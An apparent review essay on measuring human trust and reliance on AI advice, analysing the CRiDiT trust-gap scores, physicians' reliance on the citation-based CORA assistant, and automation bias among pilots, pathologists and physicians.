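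Participants in the legal tasks may have been better calibrated, so a low rate there is not necessarily a failure. The lower threshold did make the system more sensitive, since the legal rate would have been only 54% with hiring's threshold of 0.08. But a gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in different tasks, so the smaller legal gaps could reflect better judgment or just the way the scores behave in legal work.

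The system's remaining fault is its response to over-trust. Its policy was to give explanations, but corrections narrowed the trust gap in all six cases where the observer used them on an over-trusting participant. Explanations that only added information narrowed it in one of four cases. Ding and colleagues conclude that the policy had explanations and corrections the wrong way round.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the observer counted every correction as positive evidence, so *M* rose automatically. In three of the six cases, the participant's trust rose too, and the gap narrowed only because *M* rose more. The result doesn't show that corrections make anyone more careful with the next answer, though correcting a flawed answer is useful and trust in the corrected answer may well be justified. For over-trust, the policy prescribed explanations that state the system's limits,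 but only one was given in that state, and it narrowed the gap. The observer also chose when to intervene, often just after a participant's trust had fallen, so the comparison between corrections and explanations isn't a fair test of either.

The standard warning to verify the output seems to have had little effect. When over-trusting participants saw only this warning, their trust score stayed the same at 21 of 26 steps.

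### When subtracting the scores is meaningful

Subtracting trustworthiness from trust makes sense when both numbers refer to the same quantity. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) defines an agent's reliability as its probability of succeeding at a task, and trust as the user's estimate of that probability. If a user expects a drone to inspect roads correctly 90% of the time and it does so 50% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points.

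Okamura and Yamada considered the user's estimate too hard to measure during use, so they detected over-trust from the user's choices instead of computing a gap. In their online experiment, 116 people looked for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could rely on its automatic inspection or examine the road image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather, when people were expected to do better by eye. If a participant chose the automatic inspection at least twice in three checkpoints when manual inspection would have been better, the system treated this as over-trust and gave a warning. Simple warnings changed participants' choices, while participants who received none kept relying on the automatic inspection.

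This method requires researchers to know only whether the person or the machine is better at the task, but it can't measure how large the gap is. Its results can also reflect convenience rather than trust.

CRiDiT's two scores measure different things. *H* combines past acceptances with ratings of the chatbot, the participant's self-confidence and the importance of the task, so an *H* of 0.876 doesn't mean that the participant expects 87.6% of the answers to be right. An *M* of 0.730 likewise isn't the share of answers that are right, because *M* combines an exam score with an observer's labels, which Ding and colleagues describe as judgments "rather than measurements of output quality". CRiDiT therefore lacks the independent evidence of performance that Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, considers necessary for assessing calibration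 directly.

As a result, the gap can change for reasons unrelated to miscalibration. If the participant notices a chatbot mistake that the observer doesn't record, *H* falls while *M* stays the same, and the log records a shift towards under-trust even though the participant was right to be wary. If a participant types a confusing prompt and gets a bad answer, *M* can fall as if the chatbot were at fault.

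Ding and colleagues argue that, under the theories behind them, both scores are expected probabilities that the system is trustworthy. But they acknowledge that nobody has checked whether the two are comparable, and putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them so. For example, a questionnaire answer of 4 out of 7 becomes 0.50. Dividing by 7 instead would keep the answers in the same order but give 0.57. If *M* were 0.57, a legal participant with an average of 4 would be under-trusting by the first method and calibrated by the second.

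Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, raise a more basic objection. They treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and find it "unclear how a certain degree of trust could align with specific system characteristics". Instead, they argue, a person's perception of how trustworthy a system is can match how trustworthy it actually is. A lawyer may correctly believe that a chatbot is right 95% of the time and still refuse to use it for a case where one false citation would be disastrous. *H* would record only that she rejects its answers, and CRiDiT would classify this as under-trust, even though her belief is accurate. The objection doesn't apply to a gap based on the accuracy people expect, because that is a belief about the system.

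Each of CRiDiT's scores may still be informative on its own. *H* did not change at all after 16 of the 25 flaws the observer recorded, and Ding and colleagues conclude that participants more often absorbed a flaw than reacted to it. This conclusion needs checking, because almost any new acceptance or rejection would change *H* slightly under the published formulas. An identical score may therefore mean that the participant's next decision was left out of the calculation. Participants could also see both scores on the screen. Like a display of the AI's confidence, seeing the scores may have influenced the trust they were meant to help measure.

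### The proposed remedy

Ding and colleagues propose that the next version should act on the evidence behind the scores instead of the difference between them. The difference doesn't show which score is wrong. If the system records what changed each score, it can distinguish a participant who lost trust over a false citation and needs a better answer from one who disliked the wording of a correct answer and may only need an explanation.

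They would work out which side is at fault by using tasks where researchers already know how good each option is. If a participant chooses the weaker option, the error is the participant's. This requires tasks that vary naturally in difficulty. In their own study, the tasks were so simple that the chatbot's answers were adequate unless the observer planted a flaw.

In the proposed system, *M* would also start from performance on the same kind of task. The system would not report whether trust is calibrated until there was enough evidence. Software would record events instead of an observer, and researchers would randomize the type and timing of interventions to measure their effects.

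Two of their other proposals are less convincing. One is the option of adjusting the thresholds to the usual size of the gaps in each setting. This would pick out unusual users, but if everyone over-trusted the chatbot by the same amount, it might flag nobody. The other is to make corrections the standard response to over-trust, which could again close the gap by raising *M* while users remained just as careless.

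Using questions with known answers would solve more of the problem than any change to the formulas, because researchers could then subtract the chatbot's actual accuracy from the accuracy participants expect. In real legal work, a chatbot could calculate this gap only from test questions mixed in with the user's own.

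## Dermatologists using an AI that cites sources

Exam questions have known answers, so researchers can count how often an AI system's advice corrects a mistake and how often it causes one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

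The system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then gives a language model the ten most relevant passages. The model answers from those passages and lists the ones it used. In this experiment, the model was Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers.

For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and marked whether each cited passage supported it, and finally kept or changed the original answer. The passages appeared without their titles so that physicians would not approve one just because it came from a respected textbook. Nobody told the physicians that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

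| Answer alone | Right after CORA | Wrong after CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a ratio of almost five to one. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

### Calculating RAIR and RSR

CORA agreed with most of the 498 answers that were right at first and stayed right, so those answers are weak evidence of whether physicians can resist bad advice. To exclude such cases, Schemmer and colleagues base relative self-reliance (RSR) only on cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) only on cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.

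- Among the 215 decisions where the physician was wrong at first, CORA was right in 171. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these, so RAIR = 110/171 = 64.3%.
- Among the 521 decisions where the physician was right at first, CORA was wrong in 48. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, so RSR = 31/48 = 64.6%.

Each rate means little without the other, since someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. Someone who accepts its answer at random in 60% of disagreements can expect a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 40%. For anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, the two rates add up to about 100%. The physicians' rates add up to 128.9%, because they accepted 64.3% of the right advice and only 35.4% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

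The same calculation casts doubt on part of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong half of the time. The group that saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, and Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants accepted right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate (29.6% and 28.1%), so they were probably reluctant to change their answers at all. A second group also saw the words that had influenced the AI. Its RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, and its RSR was about the same.

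That experiment also measured trust with a short questionnaire. People who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they accepted more of its advice, whether or not the advice was right.

### Why the physicians did worse than CORA alone

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying all its answers. Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for a person to improve on the AI, assuming that nothing changes where the two agree at first:

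RSR × (cases where only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right).

For the physicians, the left side is 31, the number of CORA's errors they avoided, and the right side is 61, the number of times they rejected its right answer. Their RAIR and RSR were almost equal, but CORA was right in far more of the disagreements than they were, so they made more errors by rejecting its advice than by accepting it.

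Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The physicians did not meet this standard. Chanda and colleagues still place them in the "appropriate-reliance quadrant" of a chart, because both of the physicians' rates were fairly high. The chart does not show that the physicians made CORA's answers less accurate.

The physicians lost more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, although the paper's title warns of false reliance. This fits Guo and colleagues' argument that people can rely on an AI too little even when they also accept some of its errors. That doesn't mean physicians should copy CORA. A physician may reasonably consider it worse to abandon a correct diagnosis because of an AI than to miss one she would have missed anyway, but the two count equally in a total of right answers.

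### The six reversals that RSR leaves out

Only 17 of the 23 right answers that the physicians gave up count against them in RSR. Chanda and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their figures show that in the other six decisions, the physician abandoned a right answer that matched CORA's.

RSR omits these six because it covers only disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that a final answer can count as reliance if it matches neither the first answer nor the advice. The physicians may have clicked the wrong option, had second thoughts, or read something in a cited passage that suggested a different answer.

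The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and none of these ended with the right answer. This suggests that thinking again did not often correct mistakes, but the evidence is not conclusive. These questions may have been especially hard, and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged physicians from looking further.

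### When a citation seemed to support the answer

Both rates changed greatly depending on whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's judgment | Accepted right advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No passage supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

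When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. (These 23 cases are not the 23 overturned answers in the first table. The numbers match by coincidence.)

With so few cases, one different decision would change the RSR of 34.8% by more than four points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%, and the interval for cases without apparent support runs from 79.2% to 100%. The two don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because Chanda and colleagues calculated them by resampling physicians, not questions. Three physicians answered each of 192 questions, so a few misleading questions could account for many of the 48 decisions behind RSR.

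It is also unclear whether the citations caused the difference. The physicians rated the passages themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, and nobody randomly assigned good or bad citations to them. They were supposed to judge each passage without considering whether the answer was correct, but this is hard. A physician who finds CORA's answer plausible may see support in a vague passage and also adopt the answer. One who is sure of her own answer may read the same passage more critically and reject CORA's. The pattern in the table could then appear even if the citations didn't affect anyone's decision.

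Randomised experiments make it more likely that citing sources has some effect on trust or reliance. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, randomly assigned 274 participants to different explanations of an AI's advice. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random. To test the effect on physicians, they propose pairing both right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

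Chanda and colleagues conclude that physicians' judgment of the citations was reliable when they saw no support in them, but not when they saw some. They attribute the errors to physicians mistaking relevance for proof. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact that decides the question.

If the aim is to get more answers right, the counts support the opposite conclusion. When physicians saw support and disagreed with CORA, they gave up their own answer 108 times, which corrected 93 errors and caused 15. When they saw no support, they did not adopt CORA's answer in 56 disagreements, and they were right in 23 and wrong in 33. Apparent support was also a useful sign of accuracy, as CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others.

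Worryingly, physicians were much less selective about the AI's advice when a passage appeared to support it. In those cases they accepted 76.9% of the right advice and 65.2% of the wrong advice, a difference of about 12 points, compared with 26 points when they saw no support.

Better models will make this harder to study. With GPT-5, CORA correctly answered 93.0% of the larger set of questions from which the physicians' questions came. At that accuracy, an experiment of the same size would yield about 27 decisions for RSR instead of 48, if physicians knew the answer to the same share of the questions that CORA got wrong. Researchers could add wrong answers on purpose, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but people would then be using a less accurate system than the real one.

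### Three ways to classify the same decision

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments took the traditional view, in which researchers compare the advice only with the final answer. Another ten took the appropriateness view, the source of RAIR and RSR. The remaining two took the dominance view, in which researchers assess whether the technology's influence on a decision is beneficial or harmful, with a name for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

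The table applies all three to the physicians' decisions. The number in each row follows from the published counts.

| First answer | CORA | Final answer | Decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
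| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
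| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The views differ most on the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong throughout. The traditional view counts these as over-reliance, even though the physicians made the mistake before seeing any advice, while the appropriateness view excludes them. For the 110 corrected errors, the views differ only in terminology. "Beneficial over-reliance" here means giving up one's own answer for a better one, though the term sounds contradictory if over-reliance means accepting wrong advice.

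These choices greatly affect the results. Under the traditional view, the physicians over-relied on 61 of CORA's 92 wrong answers (66.3%) and under-relied on 67 of its 644 right ones (10.4%), which makes them look far too trusting. Under the appropriateness view, they gave in to wrong advice in 35.4% of the relevant cases and rejected right advice in 35.7%, so the two failures look equally common. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance another way, as the share of all initial disagreements in which a person changes a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI. By that formula, the physicians' rate is below 8%. A reader who compares "over-reliance" in two studies without checking the formulas could be badly misled.

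Researchers who take the dominance view use odds ratios instead of shares. Casolin and colleagues give the formula for automation bias, in which *d* is the number of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice, *k* is the number they kept against wrong advice, and *N* is the number of all decisions:

automation bias = [*d* / (*N* − *d*)] × [(*N* − *k*) / *k*].

Values above 1 mean that people follow the AI's errors more often than they resist them. For the physicians, *d* is 17, *k* is 31 and *N* is 736, which gives 0.54. The value was about 1.9 when they saw a supporting passage and below 0.1 when they saw none. Because *N* is much larger than *d* and *k*, the result is close to *d*/*k* and adds little to RSR.

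The appropriateness view is the best of the three for judging how people respond to disagreement. But it doesn't fully measure an AI's effects, because it leaves out the six right answers that physicians shared with CORA and then abandoned, and the 44 errors that CORA may have reinforced. Publishing all eight counts would let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### What agreement, switching and accuracy miss

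*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two simpler measures, the agreement rate and the switch rate. The agreement rate is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

The physicians' agreement rate was between 78% and 87%. We can't calculate it exactly because the counts don't include how often they and CORA chose the same wrong option. In 467 of these agreements, the physician had already chosen the right answer alone, so a high agreement rate mainly shows that the physicians could already answer many of the questions CORA got right.

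The switch rate leaves out those cases. Among the 219 disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, physicians gave up their own answer in 127, or 58%. Of these changes, 110 were for the better and 17 for the worse. The switch rate counts both kinds equally, so it doesn't measure whether switching improved physicians' answers.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) call both measures insufficient in *Under what influence*. They analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely. It was greatest with X-rays, while clinicians who read MRI scans tended to stick to their first answers, which limited how much the AI could help.

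Sixteen of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported final accuracy, which takes account of who was right but can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a new version of CORA led the physicians to correct 14 more errors and give up 14 more right answers. Accuracy would stay at 82.6%, while RAIR would rise to 72.5% and RSR would fall to 35.4%.

High accuracy can also be luck. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a person who cannot tell good advice from bad and follows an AI on seven of ten yes-or-no questions. If the AI is right on seven of the ten, they calculate that this person has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

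Five of the reviewed experiments reported accuracy only for cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The physicians were right in 141 of 219 such cases (64.4%). This measure leaves out the easy agreements, but it still depends on how accurate the AI is. Always following CORA would have given 78.1% accuracy on the same cases.

### How asking for a first answer changes the task

Without a first answer, researchers can still find out how often people followed right and wrong advice. In yes-or-no tasks, Schoeffer and colleagues show that three totals are enough. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of cases, people follow it on 70%, and their final accuracy is 80%. The share of cases in which they followed right advice is

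(70 + 70 + 80 − 100) / 2 = 60%.

They therefore followed wrong advice in 10% of cases, rejected right advice in 10% and rejected wrong advice in 20%.

But these figures don't show what the advice changed. Of the 61 wrong final answers that physicians gave when CORA was also wrong, 44 were already wrong before the physicians saw its advice. Without a record of their first answers, all 61 would look like harm done by CORA. Schemmer and colleagues argue that misleading a competent person is ethically different from failing to help someone who would have been wrong anyway.

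However, asking people for a first answer may make them rely on the AI less. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that anchoring on the first answer lowered RAIR in their hotel experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people classified everyday images with an AI's help. Those who answered first followed the AI less often and were less accurate than those who saw its advice from the start. Physicians who open CORA before forming an opinion might therefore accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, than the 46 physicians in the CORA experiment did.

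To address this, Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting what people would have answered alone, using a model trained on the answers of people who did the same task without an AI. Researchers could also randomly assign some physicians to work alone and others to see the advice immediately. The difference in accuracy between the groups would measure the average effect of the advice, but researchers still wouldn't know which physicians it had corrected or misled.

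### Participants and tasks

Few studies in this area test experienced physicians on questions in their own field. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, mostly lay people or crowd workers, and around 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. People who know little about a task start with few correct answers and have little to lose by giving them up, so RSR from such an experiment is a poor guide to how a dermatologist will respond to bad advice about a rash.

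Even so, the physicians answered written questions and had no patient to examine. The questions also came only from the 45.5% of a larger collection for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. In a clinic, physicians would also ask questions for which CORA finds too little evidence, and its citations might then be weaker.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) objects more broadly that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy miss other ways an AI can be valuable to clinicians. A physician who keeps her original answer may still have learned something from a passage CORA found, but none of the eight combinations would record this.

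The eight combinations also require every answer to be either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that much generative AI output has no single correct version. If a chatbot drafts a treatment plan with the right drug and the wrong dose, and the physician corrects the dose, she has accepted part of its advice and rejected part. To calculate RAIR and RSR, researchers would have to divide the plan into separate decisions, and the results would depend on how they divided it.

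## Clinicians and pilots given wrong advice

CORA answered every question the physicians saw, so it could mislead them only by giving a wrong answer. A system that monitors an aircraft or a patient can also fail by giving no warning. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how people respond to both failures. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated system doesn't flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

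In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed both errors to people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights where both errors could occur. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

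### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a simpler experiment with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

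The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong prompt for another six. The table shows the average number of events that participants handled correctly. Skitka doesn't report the 6.0 for people without the aid, but it follows from the totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
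| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, and 23% of participants with the aid followed all six. They did better overall than those without the aid, because it helped them catch about 11 events they would otherwise have missed and caused only about six errors. If people behaved the same way however often the aid failed, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about 20% of events.

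After the flights, participants estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its prompts were right. The true figure was 94% for both. By these estimates, they trusted the aid too little, yet they had followed 65% of its wrong prompts, so a negative trust gap doesn't rule out over-reliance. Participants who thought the aid had given more wrong prompts made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Those who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task made more commission errors, and this correlation was stronger (0.66).

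Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Having a partner, being told to verify every prompt, and seeing the word "Verify" on the screen made no significant difference to omission or commission errors. Teaching people explicitly about both kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. The result for pairs may not apply to real crews, because the "co-pilots" also had multiplication problems to solve and couldn't watch the instruments all the time.

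### Why people stop checking

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to limited attention. People usually have several things to do at once, and a system that is nearly always right seems to need the least watching, so they attend to something else. If they are right, the errors should be most common when people are busy. Experts should make them too, because their attention is also limited, and practice and instructions should not easily prevent them.

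The simulator results only partly fit this account. The students had to use the joystick throughout, which gave them a reason to stop watching the gauges. But those with the aid followed the target no better than those without it, and they reported just as much effort. If the aid freed some of their attention, they did not visibly use it for the joystick task.

Attention also explains omission errors more easily than commission errors. A person who follows a wrong prompt may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked without taking in the reading, and both are failures of attention. But the person may also have read the gauge correctly and believed the prompt instead. The students had no good reason to do this, because they all remembered that the gauges were always accurate. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record what people look at as well as what they decide.

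### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Medical experiments usually count commission errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The percentage is hard to judge by eye because tumour cells are often much larger than the surrounding inflammatory cells, so they can fill most of an image while making up a minority of the cells.

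The experts first estimated the percentage in 20 images on their own. At least two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. Most of the experts had over 15 years of experience.

Rosbach and colleagues used an AI that made real mistakes. They trained it on one set of breast cancer images and used it on images from three sets, including one of bowel cancer. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Even so, it reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the limit.

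Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. They counted a case as automation bias if the AI was wrong and the expert was right alone but wrong with the AI. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates that experts made with the AI, or about 7%.

In another 29 cases, the AI was right and the expert moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. By following the AI across the threshold, experts therefore lost nine more right answers than they gained, even though the AI made their estimates more accurate on average. Both results are possible because an estimate can improve without crossing the threshold. If the true value is 60% and an expert moves from 80% to 65%, the error shrinks by 15 points, but both estimates are above the 25% threshold.

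### What the 7% is a percentage of

Automation bias was impossible in many of the 560 estimates, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong without it. The rate therefore depends on how often the AI makes mistakes as well as on how people respond to them. Dividing only by the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, as one minus RSR does, would isolate the response. Rosbach and colleagues don't report that number, but other experiments show how much the choice of denominator matters.

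| Experiment | Wrong advice followed | Share of all decisions | Share of cases where it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator (average per person) | 3.92 | 3.9% of 100 | 65% of 6 |
| Dermatology questions | 17 | 2.3% of 736 | 35.4% of 48 |
| Tumour cell estimates | 38 | 6.8% of 560 | Not reported |

The pathologists look the most biased of the three groups by the first percentage, but they could rank anywhere by the second. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% range in an earlier review of medical studies, and take this as a sign that automation bias is fairly stable across medicine. But similar percentages are weak evidence of that unless the systems in those studies were wrong about equally often.

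Some of the 38 cases may also have nothing to do with the AI. Experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers. If someone says 22% the first time and 28% the second, and the AI's estimate is also above 25%, the case can count as automation bias even if the expert ignored the AI. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that made both estimates without the AI, so they can't say how often this happened. The same applies to the 29 improvements.

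### Weight of advice

Counting switches wastes information when the answer is a number, because people can move part of the way toward the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees an AI prediction of 60%, and settles on 45%. The weight of advice is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the pathologist had moved away from the advice, to 15%, the weight would be −0.5.

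The measure doesn't work when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. It is also erratic when the two are close. For example, someone who changes their estimate from 30% to 36% after seeing advice of 32% has a weight of 3. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides such reactions.

Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1. They divided the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. For the pathologist who moves from 30% to 45%, this also gives 0.5. But for the one who moves away from the advice to 15%, it gives 15 / (15 + 45) = 0.25, which looks like a small move toward the AI.

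The average in their experiment was 0.51. According to research they cite, people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. But 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence, because ordinary variation between an expert's two estimates raises the score. Suppose an expert first says 30%, the AI predicts 32%, and two weeks later the expert ignores the AI and says 25%. The score is still 5 / (5 + 7) = 0.42.

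They also fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The expert's first estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. This model accounts for the direction of each move, but it has a similar weakness. Because the AI and the expert both work from the same image, the prediction of an AI that is at all accurate will help to predict the expert's second estimate, even if the expert never sees that prediction. A comparison group that estimated twice without the AI would show how much of the 0.44 comes from the AI's influence.

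### Anchoring and automation bias

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the pull toward the AI's number as anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have seen. Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiments found this effect even with irrelevant numbers. Unlike automation bias, anchoring can therefore happen without an automated system.

In this experiment, an expert can shift substantially toward a wrong prediction without the case counting as automation bias. If the true value is 8%, an expert who moves from 10% to 16% after seeing a prediction of 22% has gone halfway to the wrong number, but the case doesn't count because all of these values are below 25%. A move of only two points, from 24% to match a wrong prediction of 26%, does count because it crosses that threshold.

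Moving toward advice isn't necessarily a bias. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the size of the expert's, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, so an expert who gives it a weight of 0.5 relies on it too little. The experts also moved toward the AI when its prediction was further from the truth than their own first estimate, which is better evidence of a problem. They moved less in these cases, so they had some sense of when the AI was wrong.

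### Why time pressure made errors larger but not more frequent

Automation bias occurred equally often with and without the ten-second limit, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But the average error in those cases was larger with the limit, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it.

This can happen because the count records only whether an estimate crosses 25%, not how far past it the estimate goes. Suppose the true value is 15%, an expert's first estimate is 20%, and the AI predicts 60%. If the expert gives the AI's prediction a weight of 0.4, the final estimate is 36%, an error of 21 points. With a weight of 0.6, the final estimate is 44%, an error of 29 points, but either result counts as one case of automation bias.

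Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. By their calculation, the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people with less time to think save effort by moving closer to the AI's number. This is plausible, but the average rise is too small to explain the larger errors. The errors grew by 8.4 points, while an extra weight of 0.06 moves the final estimate by only 2.4 points when the AI and the expert are 40 points apart.

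The rest could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference in error size for significance, because there were so few cases. Treating the two sets of 19 cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points smaller under time pressure to 21 points larger. The finding that frequency stayed the same is equally uncertain, because 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of a normal working day, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

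### Physicians who had trained to use AI

If automation bias comes from not knowing that AI makes mistakes, teaching people about those mistakes should prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

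The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians, who did not know each participant's group, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

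| Average result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the reasoning score in them fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

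The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after a course of this kind. It can't show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group. Skitka's experiment offers better evidence on training because it compared different instructions. Explaining the two kinds of error prevented about a third of commission errors, but the participants were students doing a simple task shortly after the lesson.

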